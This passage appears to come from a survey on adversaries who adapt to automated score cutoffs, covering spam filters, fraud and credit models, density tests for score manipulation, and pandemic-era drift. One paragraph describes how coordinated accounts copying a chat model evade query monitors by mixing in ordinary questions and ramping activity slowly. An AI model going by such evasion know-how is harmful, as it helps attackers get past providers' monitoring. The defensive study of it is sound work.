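Attackers can also choose attempts that are less likely to be blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of blocked attempts by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some of their methods needed far more attempts in total. Limits on ordinary use make such attacks harder. Salmani and colleagues calculate that an attack on X with 100 blocked attempts and a million others would need 10 accounts to cover the violations, but about 400 to stay within the limit of 2,400 posts a day. Their own method takes both blocked and other attempts into account and does up to 40% better than earlier attacks in some settings, so the defender's advantage can shrink. Even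 so, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, considers a few hundred blocked attempts plenty to alert an operator.

### Detecting repeated attempts

An attacker who learns from feedback usually submits many similar cases, which an operator can look for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a system that does this for image classifiers. It groups similar images, then checks whether each score in a group is related to the ones before it, which would suggest that someone is adjusting each attempt based on the last result.

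The system found all the attacks, within an average of 20 attempts on small images and 45 on larger ones. Its false positive rate was zero on small images and 6% on larger ones. An older detector, Blacklight, found 97% of the attacks on small images and 91% on larger ones. Its false positive rates were 31% and 42%, mostly because it flagged similar pictures from surveillance cameras. After tuning, Blacklight had no false positives but found only 67% and 54% of the attacks. The paper defines the false positive rate in two different ways, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates.

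Payments may be harder to check this way because an honest customer whose payment fails may try again with a smaller amount. This produces similar cases with related scores, which could look like probing in both steps of the check.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a provider could detect groups that question a chat model in order to train a copy of it. These groups want the model's answers rather than a score cutoff, but each of their accounts also looks ordinary on its own. Khilar added 50 coordinated accounts to records of real chats. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the groups. A monitor that looked for accounts with similar shifts in topic caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When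 the accounts mixed in ordinary questions, a version designed for this caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

The coordinated accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that combined good detection with a low false alarm rate. Detection also fell sharply if a group slowly increased its activity during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold. As in the bank simulation, the attacker had supplied some of the data that defined normal behaviour. Honest users running a standard test of the chat model from small groups of accounts also triggered the alarm, in about 80% of weeks.

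### Real attackers' knowledge, budgets and persistence

The researchers chose how much each attacker knew, and the results depended heavily on that choice. None of these experiments measured how much real fraudsters know about the systems they attack.

The number of tests an adversary can run also varies widely. Khilar cites a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to try to copy its models. If each account lasted for 20 attempts, together they would allow 480,000 tests, about seven times as many as the most thorough spam search. A small fraud group may have far fewer accounts, so a suspension rule that stops it might hardly slow a large operation.

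Real attackers may also put in less effort than simulated ones. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only when the gain seemed worth the effort. In the Taobao data, 67% of fake purchases came from buyers with no recorded interactions, compared with 4% of honest purchases. Taobao's experts attribute these frauds to simple, cheap scripts. But the count includes only frauds that the company had labelled, so it may miss the best-disguised ones.

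The experiments provide even less evidence about persistence. Lowd and Meek tested a single round of retraining, and the main test by Lee and colleagues used only the first 50 attempts of each attack. After a failure, a real fraudster may move to an easier target or return months later with a method nobody has simulated.

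## Spam filters in use, from word statistics to learned ranking

Email providers have run automatic filters against real spammers since the late 1990s, so their experience includes the persistent efforts by spammers that short experiments leave out. Consumer email providers rarely have staff examine doubtful messages. The filter either delivers a message or moves it to a spam folder, and recipients review these decisions by reporting spam in the inbox and occasionally retrieving a legitimate message from the spam folder.

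### From word probabilities to a score

The first filters Microsoft shipped learned from mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, and the company left the filters unchanged for many months. Spam hardly changed at first, so words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of it. In 1998, Sahami and colleagues described a naive Bayes filter that, according to Fawcett (2003) in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, classed a message as spam only if its estimated probability of being spam was at least 0.999. By the cost rule given earlier, this cutoff suits a user who thinks losing one legitimate message is as bad as receiving 999 spam messages.

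The programmer Paul Graham made the method popular. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail. If a word $w$ occurs $b_w$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g_w$ times in $n_g$ legitimate ones, its spam probability is

$$p_w=\frac{b_w/n_b}{b_w/n_b+2g_w/n_g}.$$

Graham kept these probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored rare words and gave unknown words 0.4. When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

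$$P=\frac{\prod p_w}{\prod p_w+\prod(1-p_w)}.$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds for each word. In Graham's mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 0.99, or odds of 99, and "shortest" had a probability of 0.047, or odds of about 0.05. A message with only these two words would have spam odds of about 4.9, or a probability of 0.83.

The 2 in the first formula protects legitimate mail. Fawcett describes it as treating a wrongly blocked message as twice as bad as a missed spam. But the doubling applies to every word, so it can halve the odds of spam as many as fifteen times, reducing them by a factor of about 33,000.

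Graham blocked messages that scored above 0.9, but he noted that the exact cutoff hardly mattered because few scores fell in the middle, as is usual with naive Bayes. Fifteen words that each have a spam probability of 0.99, which he found typical of spam, give odds of about $10^{30}$ that a message is spam. A large change in the share of spam would have no visible effect on such a score. It would affect only borderline messages. For example, one unusual spam message scored 0.9027 and would have scored 0.82, below the cutoff, if its odds had halved. The cutoff was therefore less likely to go out of date than the word probabilities.

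On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. One spam message got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other words from his work. He wanted each user to have a separate filter, partly because a spammer can't tune one message to vocabulary that differs between inboxes.

### Spam written to beat the filters

A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported a filtering rate above 99.7%, along with the first spam designed to defeat filters like Graham's. Spammers added random dictionary words and passages from books, which had little effect because such text didn't resemble Graham's mail. They also disguised telltale words, but the disguised spellings were stronger evidence of spam. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998, since hardly anyone uses the second spelling in a legitimate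 message.

Most of the 0.3% of spam that got through consisted of a short, neutral sentence and a link to a website with the sales pitch. Graham thought the only promising way to beat the filters was to rewrite spam in ordinary language, which spammers' software couldn't do and which he said would take AI.

Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, measured how spammers changed their methods. In 2003, 5% of the spam it received hid letters by writing them as HTML codes. This was easy to detect, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML comments rose from 7% to 15%, because the comments can take many forms. Spammers also sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts to see which messages arrived.

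Graham's figures come from one person's mail and his own count. He also quoted a rate of 99.9% from Brian Burton, who wrote the SpamProbe filter. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (Cormack and Lynam, 2006) tested SpamProbe on another person's mail. The filter missed 1.03% of the spam, about ten times as much as Burton's figure implies, and blocked 0.34% of the legitimate messages. It began the test with an empty memory, which accounts for some of the difference.

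### No fixed share of spam

Fawcett tried to measure how much the base rate of spam, its share of all mail, changes over time. He had no complete record of one person's mail, so he combined records from two people. One had received an average of 146 spam messages a week in 2002, and Fawcett had saved about 12 legitimate messages a week. If one inbox had received both, the weekly share of spam would have ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. This range is rough because the mail came from different people and Fawcett counted only the legitimate messages he had saved. Kristian Eide provided better evidence by counting all his own mail for a month. His daily share of spam ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so the odds that a message was spam, before considering its content, were 19 times as high on the highest day as on the lowest.

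Spammers and legitimate senders act independently, so Fawcett expected their volumes to vary independently. He concluded, "No fixed prior will be correct." The prior is the share of spam that a filter assumes before reading a message. He suggested that a filter could use an average of recent shares that gives less weight to older ones. Combining millions of inboxes smooths out individual variation for a large provider, but not a worldwide surge. In 2002, spammers found many unprotected mail servers in Asia, and some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain countries.

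The changing share also affects which filter is best. Fawcett assumed that a wrongly blocked message costs ten times as much as a missed spam. If $b$ is the share of spam, then missed spam accounts for a fraction

$$\frac{b}{b+10(1-b)}$$

of the possible cost. In Eide's month, this ranged from 0.04 to 0.47. Within that range, a filter that misses little spam but blocks some good mail could be the better choice one day and the worse one the next.

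The content of spam also changed. Fawcett counted a word as bursting if it appeared more than four times in a week and exceeded its weekly average at the 1% significance level. With 52 weeks to test, chance alone could produce about one false burst for every two words. But "nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all burst in the same week, as a well-known scam spread. "Christmas" burst late in the year, while words like "free" and "click" recurred. In April 2003, sellers sent large amounts of spam offering playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign then stopped, and its words soon lost most of their value as signs of spam.

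### Fixed rules and filters that learn

Testing filters on realistic mail was difficult because few people would publish their correspondence. *Spam*, a history by Brunton (2013), describes several attempts to get around this. One group replaced every word with a number, which prevented others from trying different ways of splitting up the text. Another used messages from a linguistics mailing list, but the list's narrow subject made legitimate mail too easy to recognize.

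Cormack and Lynam used the real mail of one person, who received 49,086 messages between August 2003 and March 2004. They gave the messages to each filter in order and told it the correct answer after each decision. SpamAssassin, one of the filters, combined handwritten rules with a component that learned from words, and it blocked a message if the total score exceeded a fixed cutoff. The researchers tested several versions:

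| SpamAssassin version | Spam missed at the start | Spam missed at the end | Legitimate mail blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 7.73% | 11.37% | 0.19% |
| Learning only | 2.51% | 1.74% | 0.17% |
| Both, with corrections | 1.68% | 1.36% | 0.07% |
| Both, without corrections | 16.07% | 2.67% | 0.07% |

The first version kept the same rules and cutoff throughout but missed about 50% more spam by the end than at the start, so the spam must have become harder for those rules to catch. None of the learning filters got noticeably worse. The version without corrections trained its learning part on the fixed rules' classifications, and it improved greatly after a poor start.

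Spam rose from 75.7% to 86.6% of messages over the same months. For every 100 legitimate messages, the fixed rules let through about 24 spam messages at the start and 73 at the end. The version with both parts and corrections missed a slightly smaller share of spam by the end, but its user would still have seen more spam, about 9 messages per 100 legitimate ones, up from 5.

The test assumed perfect feedback, but the mailbox's owner had missed some mistakes in daily use. After his corrections, the records still listed about 1% of the spam as legitimate.

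### Better models and the supply of labels

Developers then moved from naive Bayes to logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs). Like the maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek attacked, both fit the weights of all words together, so two words that always occur together don't count twice. In logistic regression, the sum of the weights is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. An SVM's weights leave the widest possible gap between spam and legitimate messages. Its score is a message's distance from the boundary, not a probability, so an operator has to choose the cutoff using labelled mail. These methods could halve the spam that got past naive Bayes.

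Spam filters still needed current labels. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message they had received was spam or good. This produced labels for ordinary delivered mail as well as for the filter's mistakes, though volunteers may not be typical users.

Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, measured what happens when labels run short. The track was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests supported by the US government. Their filters used every sequence of four characters as a feature, so a disguised word still shared features with the original. "Viagra" and "V1agra", for example, both contain "agra". The table shows, for one filter on 75,419 public messages, how often a randomly chosen spam message scored lower than a randomly chosen legitimate one:

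| Labels available to the filter | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Every message | 0.010% |
| First 10,000 messages only | 0.023% |
| 1,000 messages with uncertain scores | 0.014% |
| First 1,000 messages only | 0.111% |
| 1,000 messages chosen at random | 2.954% |

A filter that received no labels after the first 10,000 messages made more than twice as many ranking errors as one that received every label, and nearly thirteen times as many on a private collection. Sculley and Wachman attribute this to changes in spam, but the filter with every label also had more examples to learn from, which would help even if spam had stayed the same.

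Which messages were labeled mattered more than how many. The filter did almost as well with labels for one message in 75, chosen from those that scored near the boundary, as with labels for every message. An operator that sends borderline messages to human reviewers gets similar labels. These labels help improve the ranking, but they can't show how many errors the filter makes on messages that score far from the boundary.

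Labels from one group of users also worked poorly for others. When the filter learned only from certain users' labels, it put 0.019% of pairs in their mail in the wrong order, compared with 1.75% in everyone else's.

Gmail relied on buttons that let users mark messages as spam or not spam. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007) explain in *The War Against Spam* that users label only the filter's mistakes, and many never label anything. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Undetected fraud corrupted the bank models described earlier in the same way. Google used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on, and it also used methods that learn from labelled and unlabelled mail together.

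### Signals that are costly to fake

Words are a weak basis for a filter because spammers can easily change them, so providers started to judge the sender too. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail scored each domain, such as a company's web address, after checking that the mail really came from it. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each domain and network address, using both users' reports and the filter's own decisions. It sent messages from sources with very poor records straight to spam.

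A sender earns a good record over time by sending mail that recipients want, so a spammer can't gain one by editing a message. A single spam campaign can also ruin it. To get around this, spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable free services, paying or tricking people into solving the puzzles meant to stop automatic sign-ups. They also rented infected computers, each with a new network address, for an estimated $3 a month apiece. A signal like a sender's record stays reliable only as long as faking it costs more than the delivered spam would earn.

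Google also tried to limit what spammers could learn from sending test messages. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate messages, but it would also let spammers see how close each test message came to passing the filter, so Taylor and colleagues advise against it.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*, by Ouyang, Ray and colleagues, followed such signals at a research institute from May 2009 to April 2011. The researchers had over 1.4 million messages, too many to label by hand, so they derived most labels by combining the verdicts of four content filters. The institute's first filter refused mail from blacklisted addresses. It stopped 80% of all spam in July 2010 but only 47% in September. Around that time, police action had closed several networks of infected computers, and the sources of spam had moved. Germany's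 share of the spam that passed the blacklist rose from 16% to 74%.

Blacklists depended on where spammers rented their machines, which changed rarely but suddenly. When such a change made blacklists catch less spam, a second filter that used connection details, including the sender's distance, made up for the loss. Together, the two filters stopped 82% of spam in July and 85% in September. The second filter had to be retrained on the new pattern first, because versions trained before the change performed very poorly after it.

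This study also measured how quickly a cutoff goes out of date. Ouyang and colleagues set the cutoff so that the second filter would block 0.2% of legitimate messages. When they applied it to later data, from before the sources of spam moved, the false positive rate reached 1.4% within a month, while the share of spam caught stayed fairly stable. In a sample with 15,000 legitimate messages, that would mean 210 wrongly blocked instead of 30. They concluded that the model could stay in use longer than its cutoff, which needed adjusting with data from each new month.

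One trial went better. Like the three-band policy, it used two cutoffs, one for "sure spam" and one for "sure ham" (legitimate mail), and sent everything else to a slower content filter. Models from July 2009 had a false positive rate in August of 0.10% with one set of features and 0.30% with another. An operator who checked only August might have decided that the cutoffs didn't need adjusting.

### Learned ranking in Gmail

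*Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) announced Gmail's Priority Inbox in August 2010. The feature sorts the mail that has already passed the spam filter. People largely agree on what spam is but disagree about which messages are important, so Google had the system rank messages and gave each user a separate cutoff.

Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater (2010), in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe how it works. The system predicts whether a user will act on a message, for example by opening or replying to it, within a set time. One logistic regression model covers all users, and a smaller one records how each user differs from the rest. The system adds their scores:

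$$s=s_{\text{everyone}}+s_{\text{user}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

If the general model gives a newsletter a score of 1, its probability is 73%. A user who usually ignores newsletters might have a personal score of −1.5 for it, which lowers the total $s$ to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. The message counts as important if $s$ is above the user's cutoff. When a user repeatedly corrects the system in the same direction, the system moves the cutoff immediately, before the models learn from the corrections.

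On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the general model was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal models reduced this to 38%, and adding personal cutoffs reduced it to 31%, so personalizing the cutoffs helped as much as personalizing the models. These error rates are high partly because users mostly mark messages the system got wrong. On a control group, the system was right about 80% of the time.

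The Priority Inbox model was 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate for people who actively used the feature, because marking a message as important made them more likely to read it, and reading it counted as a correct prediction. An email provider that learns from clicks can therefore overestimate its model's accuracy.

### Neural filters and disguised text

Later filters used neural networks, which need a vectorizer to turn text into numbers. If a vectorizer treats "V1agra" as an unknown word, the network can't apply what it has learned about "Viagra". Google designed its RETVec vectorizer to give misspelled words numbers close to those of the correct spelling. *RETVec* (2023) reports that networks using it classified ordinary text about 1% better than those using other vectorizers, and were up to 15% more resilient when one word in five contained a typing error.

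Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) reports that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec raised the detection rate by 38% over the baseline and lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%. The 38% gain probably describes one part of the system or a difficult group of messages, since Gmail could have caught 38% more of all spam only if it had been catching less than 73% before. The classifier also needed 83% less computing time on Google's specialized chips.

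### Whether the filters won

Spam kept growing for years after Graham predicted that good filters would make it unprofitable and that spammers would then stop sending it. It rose from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. Sending is so cheap that a spammer who loses 95% of messages to a filter can send 20 times as many. Spam fell by about half in late 2010 because criminal networks were closed, not because filters improved.

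Filters reduced spam to an occasional annoyance for most users. Ouyang and colleagues note that spam can look like a solved problem to users while administrators still pay for computing, storage and constant updates. The filters succeeded because operators kept replacing labels, features and cutoffs. At Hotmail, some techniques worked on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of release.

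A provider's claim to block 99.9% of spam may overstate its filter's accuracy, because the provider counts its own errors and learns of missed spam mainly from user reports. If users report only a quarter of the missed messages, a measured rate of 99.9% means a true rate of about 99.6%. The figure also leaves out legitimate mail that the filter blocked.

The percentage of spam a filter catches can change with the amount and kind of spam sent, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 spam messages and misses 100, for a catch rate of 99%. If infected computers then send another 90,000 crude messages and the filter stops all of them, the rate rises to 99.9%, but users still see the same 100 spam messages. It would be more useful to report the number of spam messages in the inbox per 100 legitimate ones, together with the share of legitimate mail blocked.

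### Machine-written spam

Large language models can now do the rewriting that Graham thought would require AI. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarizes a study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write over 600 different phishing emails to British members of Parliament, for less than a cent each. Spammers no longer need to send the same text to thousands of people, so filters have less repetition to detect.

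Detectors can still find much of this mail in tests. The same paper reports that a model by Nahmias and colleagues, trained only on older phishing and legitimate messages, reached an F1 score of 91% on a dataset with 333 machine-written phishing emails. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number. Another detector identified 98.96% of machine-written phishing. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) proposes using language models for defence too, by having them rewrite phishing emails to add to a detector's training data.

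Such a detector would have lower precision in a real inbox if phishing is rarer there than in the test set. These tests also use text that researchers generated, so they can't show how much of the spam people receive is machine-written.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages that people posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask for a reply. ChatGPT became widely available in the same period, but the researchers couldn't tell machine-written messages from human ones, so the timing only suggests a link. More than 95% of the scams resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure, which makes them hard to catch by matching known texts.

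The two largest groups of reply scams, romance and wrong-number messages, had no recognizable fixed structure. In 2003, Graham expected links to be the best target for filters, because about 95% of his spam contained one and spammers would find links hard to change. A fake wrong-number message doesn't need a link, and its opening may be identical to that of a message sent to the wrong number by mistake. A filter then has to rely on the sender's record or on later messages in the conversation.

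## Field evidence of cases gathering just inside a cutoff

Theory predicts that people who alter their cases to pass a cutoff stop just inside it. Scores should then show too many cases just inside the cutoff and too few just outside. Spam studies rarely show where altered messages fell relative to the cutoff, but economists have found this pattern in public records.

### Measuring the jump

Suppose a benefit goes to families that score 50 or lower on a scale from 0 (poorest) to 100, and officials lower the scores of 300 families that would otherwise just miss it. The numbers are hypothetical:

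| Score | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families, honest scores | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 850 |
| Families, recorded scores | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 |

A density test fits a separate line to the counts on each side of the cutoff, extends both lines to the cutoff and measures the gap between them. With the honest scores, both lines reach 1,025 at the cutoff, halfway between 50 and 51, so there is no gap. With the recorded scores, they reach 1,240 and 850, a gap of 390. If the counts varied only by chance, a gap larger than about 90 would occur roughly one time in twenty. McCrary published a formal version of the test in 2008.

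The deficit is easy to see here because the families came from scores just above the cutoff. It would be harder to see in the example of a million payments, where fraudsters got another 1,500 frauds approved. If all 1,500 landed just below the cutoff, in a narrow range that normally holds 4,000 payments, the count there would rise by 38%, but the deficit among the 58,000 payments in the other two bands would be only 2.6%. If they landed far below the cutoff, a density test would not detect them.

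### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidized health insurance. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or lower. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a computer program calculated the score from their answers about housing, utilities, education and the household. Sometime after July 1997, the national government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

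In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. From 1994 to 1997, the estimated jump at the cutoff score of 47 was at most 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, reached 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the study's charts show the percentage of interviews at each score.

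Politicians had used the system differently before they knew the formula. Many people thought an interview alone would get them benefits, and interviews rose sharply before the 1997 mayoral elections. After 1998, those spikes disappeared. Camacho and Conover also found a larger jump at 47 before elections in municipalities where the previous race had been close, but no such link in other months. This pattern suggests that officials lowered scores to win votes, though the main estimate rests on only 132 observations.

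The records also include about 415,000 people whose families gave suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor. A density test at the cutoff would miss them because 31 is far below 47. Someone who can make up a whole questionnaire has no reason to aim for a score just inside the cutoff, since a 31 is as easy to invent as a 47.

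Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. The government used a new, secret formula for its second poverty census, which began in 2003.

### Innocent reasons for a cluster

Rounding can produce a jump without any cheating. People often report their income in round numbers, and shops charge $49.99 instead of $50. Colombia's cutoff of 47 isn't a round number, but Camacho and Conover also checked whether the formula itself produced more scores just below 47 than just above it. They counted how many of about 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score and found no jump at 47.

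The evidence also counts against two honest explanations for the increase in low scores, that officials became better at finding poor families or that the recession of 1999 made families poorer. The number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady within each municipality. A recession would shift scores in general but wouldn't produce a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no such drop.

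It is harder to rule out that sympathetic interviewers gave families near the cutoff the benefit of the doubt. Camacho and Conover argue that this wouldn't explain why the jump appeared when it did. However, interviewers could aim for 47 only once they knew how the score worked, so the timing fits leniency too. The repeated answers are better evidence of organized cheating, because no interviewer who made small allowances would record 45,000 nearly identical people.

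Product limits are a likely cause of clusters in payments. If a bank caps daily transfers at $500, many honest customers will send exactly $500. If the bank also approves transfers automatically up to that amount, a cluster there doesn't show that anyone is avoiding review. To test for avoidance, the bank could lower the automatic limit to $450 for a random half of accounts and leave the cap at $500. People avoiding review should move to $450 once they discover the change, while those limited by the cap should stay at $500. The bank could also compare fraud rates. If fraudsters aim for the automatic limit, payments just inside it should be riskier than slightly smaller ones.

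The model can also create clusters. A simple decision tree gives the same score to every payment that ends at the same branch, so thousands of payments can share a score just below the cutoff. An operator can check for this by scoring payments from before the cutoff existed. If the cluster is already there, fraudsters can't have created it in response to the cutoff.

### Mortgage models and unrecorded information

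Even when cases don't cluster at a cutoff, a score can become unreliable if lenders stop checking what it leaves out. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors, a practice known as securitization. Investors saw reported data such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. They couldn't verify what a loan officer might learn from an interview, such as whether the borrower was about to lose a job.

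A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to pay for interviews, but one that sells it gets a price based only on the reported data. Suppose 100 applicants have identical reported data, but 80 have a 10% chance of default and the other 20 have a 50% chance. A lender that identifies and refuses the 20 will see 10% of its loans default, while one that lends to everybody will see 18%. A model trained on the first lender's loans predicts 10% for both, so it underestimates the second lender's defaults even though no applicant has lied and no credit score has changed.

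In a 2009 draft of the study, Rajan and colleagues report signs of such a change. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders were relying much more on reported data. A default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and the error grew as securitization became more common. The error was largest for the borrowers an interview would have revealed the most about, those with low credit scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the value of their homes.

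To check that the model didn't simply get worse with age, Rajan and colleagues fitted a second model to early low-documentation loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still limited. Its errors averaged about zero. Falling house prices explain part of the original model's later failure but probably not all of it. That model also underestimated defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising, and about half the error remained after the researchers updated it regularly and accounted for house prices. Mortgage models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitization, so securitization can't explain every such failure.

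This is concept drift caused by the people who use the score. A density test on credit scores might find nothing, because borrowers didn't need to change their scores. Corrections came late. In November 2007, months after securities backed by subprime loans had started to lose value, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

### Pricing manipulation in Kenya

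Some lending apps in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their credit limits, and tests whether a scoring rule can allow for this in advance.

Their model assumes that changing a habit becomes more expensive the further a person moves from normal behaviour. If a person's normal level of some behaviour is $x_0$, the rule gives it a weight of $\beta$ and $c$ measures how costly it is to change, the person's best choice is

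$$x=x_0+\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

This raises the person's score by $\beta^2/c$. Suppose a rule gives texts sent and calls received a weight of 2 each. Texts are easy to send, with a $c$ of 0.1, so the person sends 20 more and gains 40 points. Getting others to call is harder, with a $c$ of 4, so the person gains only 1 point from calls.

Manipulation makes scores less accurate because some people find it easier than others. If everyone gained 40 points, the operator could subtract 40 from every score. But Björkegren and colleagues estimated that people at the 90th percentile of this ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th percentile. If the first group gains 40 points from texts, the second gains 16, and the 24-point difference is unrelated to the trait the score should predict. The robust rule therefore uses the weights that predict best after people respond, which usually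 means giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to change.

To estimate these costs, the researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks it paid them to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers had held focus groups to find the easiest ways to manipulate the app, and they discussed such methods with participants at the start. Later, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like they belonged to a certain group, such as high earners.

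When participants learned the details of the scoring rule, the performance of standard rules fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the robust rule. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which the researchers were still revising in August 2026 under the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

Some of the predictions were weak even before anyone manipulated them. Simple rules based on three kinds of behaviour explained less than 2% of the variation in income, compared with 62% for overall phone activity. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. The experiment also doesn't show clustering, because participants were trying to look as much like high earners as possible and had no pass mark to stop at.

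### Falsified payments

Market prices give some indication of what deception costs fraudsters. Tan, Zhao and colleagues report in their 2026 conference paper *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* that a payment account about six months old sold for around $42, compared with $21 for a new one. A fraudster who expects an older account to bring in over $21 more therefore has a reason to buy one, which makes account age a less reliable sign of honesty.

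The paper uses data on business-to-business payments from a large online payment company it doesn't name. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment service. Customers complained about 200 to 300 of roughly 110,000 transactions a day, a fraud rate of about 0.2% to 0.3%. Attacks intensified after January 1, 2023, and doubled the company's rate of losses that month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found weaknesses in the detector and falsified their transactions to exploit them.

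Tan and colleagues provide some support for this conclusion. They trained one model on all the features and another that ignored each feature some of the time, more often if company experts thought it was easy to fake. After the attacks intensified, the two models disagreed much more often, as they would if fraudsters were faking the features that were easier to fake. However, a new kind of fraud with genuine features could also make them disagree. They don't report how close the fraudulent payments scored to the company's cutoff, so the payments may have been just inside it or far inside it.

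The company then used a system that combines the two models. Tan and colleagues report that the system raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and reduced daily attack attempts by 10% to 20%, while attackers moved to other payment platforms. They don't describe a comparison group, so part of the drop in attempts may have other causes.

### Accounts of score testing

*Fraud tool exploitation*, a podcast page from the fraud-prevention software vendor Sardine, describes more direct attempts to find cutoffs. It says that criminals have tested score thresholds for years and now do so on a larger scale, and that some attackers work out which vendor's tools a shop uses and then try different transactions on them. The page gives no counts, so it can't show how common this is. Sardine suggests that falling model accuracy may be a sign of probing, but a change in the base rate can also lower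 accuracy.

Card testing, in which a criminal makes small payments to learn which stolen card numbers still work, is easy to confuse with a search for the cutoff. It can produce a burst of small payments even if the criminal knows nothing about the shop's fraud score. Evidence of a search for the cutoff would be a series of attempts in which the amount or timing changes after each refusal until a payment passes, followed by more payments of the same kind. Honest customers also retry with smaller amounts, so the later payments are stronger evidence than the first success.

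Neither Tan and colleagues nor Sardine published such a series or a histogram of fraud scores around a cutoff in use. Tan and colleagues believe theirs is the first fraud-detection study to test a system on real falsified transactions, which suggests that little field data is public. Operators have a reason to keep such data private, because fraudsters could locate the cutoff from a visible jump in the histogram. Operators could avoid revealing the cutoff by publishing the size of the jump and the fraud rate on each side without the score at which it occurs.

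## The 2020 pandemic as a test of fraud, credit and moderation models

In March 2020, governments closed shops and offices to slow the spread of Covid-19, while models built on older data kept scoring payments, loans and posts. Drift usually has no clear starting date, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult, but the pandemic gave many industries the same clear date. Honest shoppers' purchases began to resemble fraud, relief programmes kept missed loan payments out of credit records, and social platforms sent their reviewers home.

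### Honest shoppers who looked like fraudsters

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites the pandemic as an example of drift caused by honest customers, whose behavior, unlike fraudsters', mostly doesn't change in response to the system's decisions.

American Express scores payments with a sequence of decision trees. According to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit*, which is based on interviews with the company's staff, the trees check, for example, whether the customer has used the shop in the past six months and whether the amount is unusually high. If the resulting probability of fraud is above a threshold, the company declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine. In March 2020, honest customers searched one unfamiliar supermarket after another for supplies, bought prescriptions online for the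 first time and spent large sums at once.

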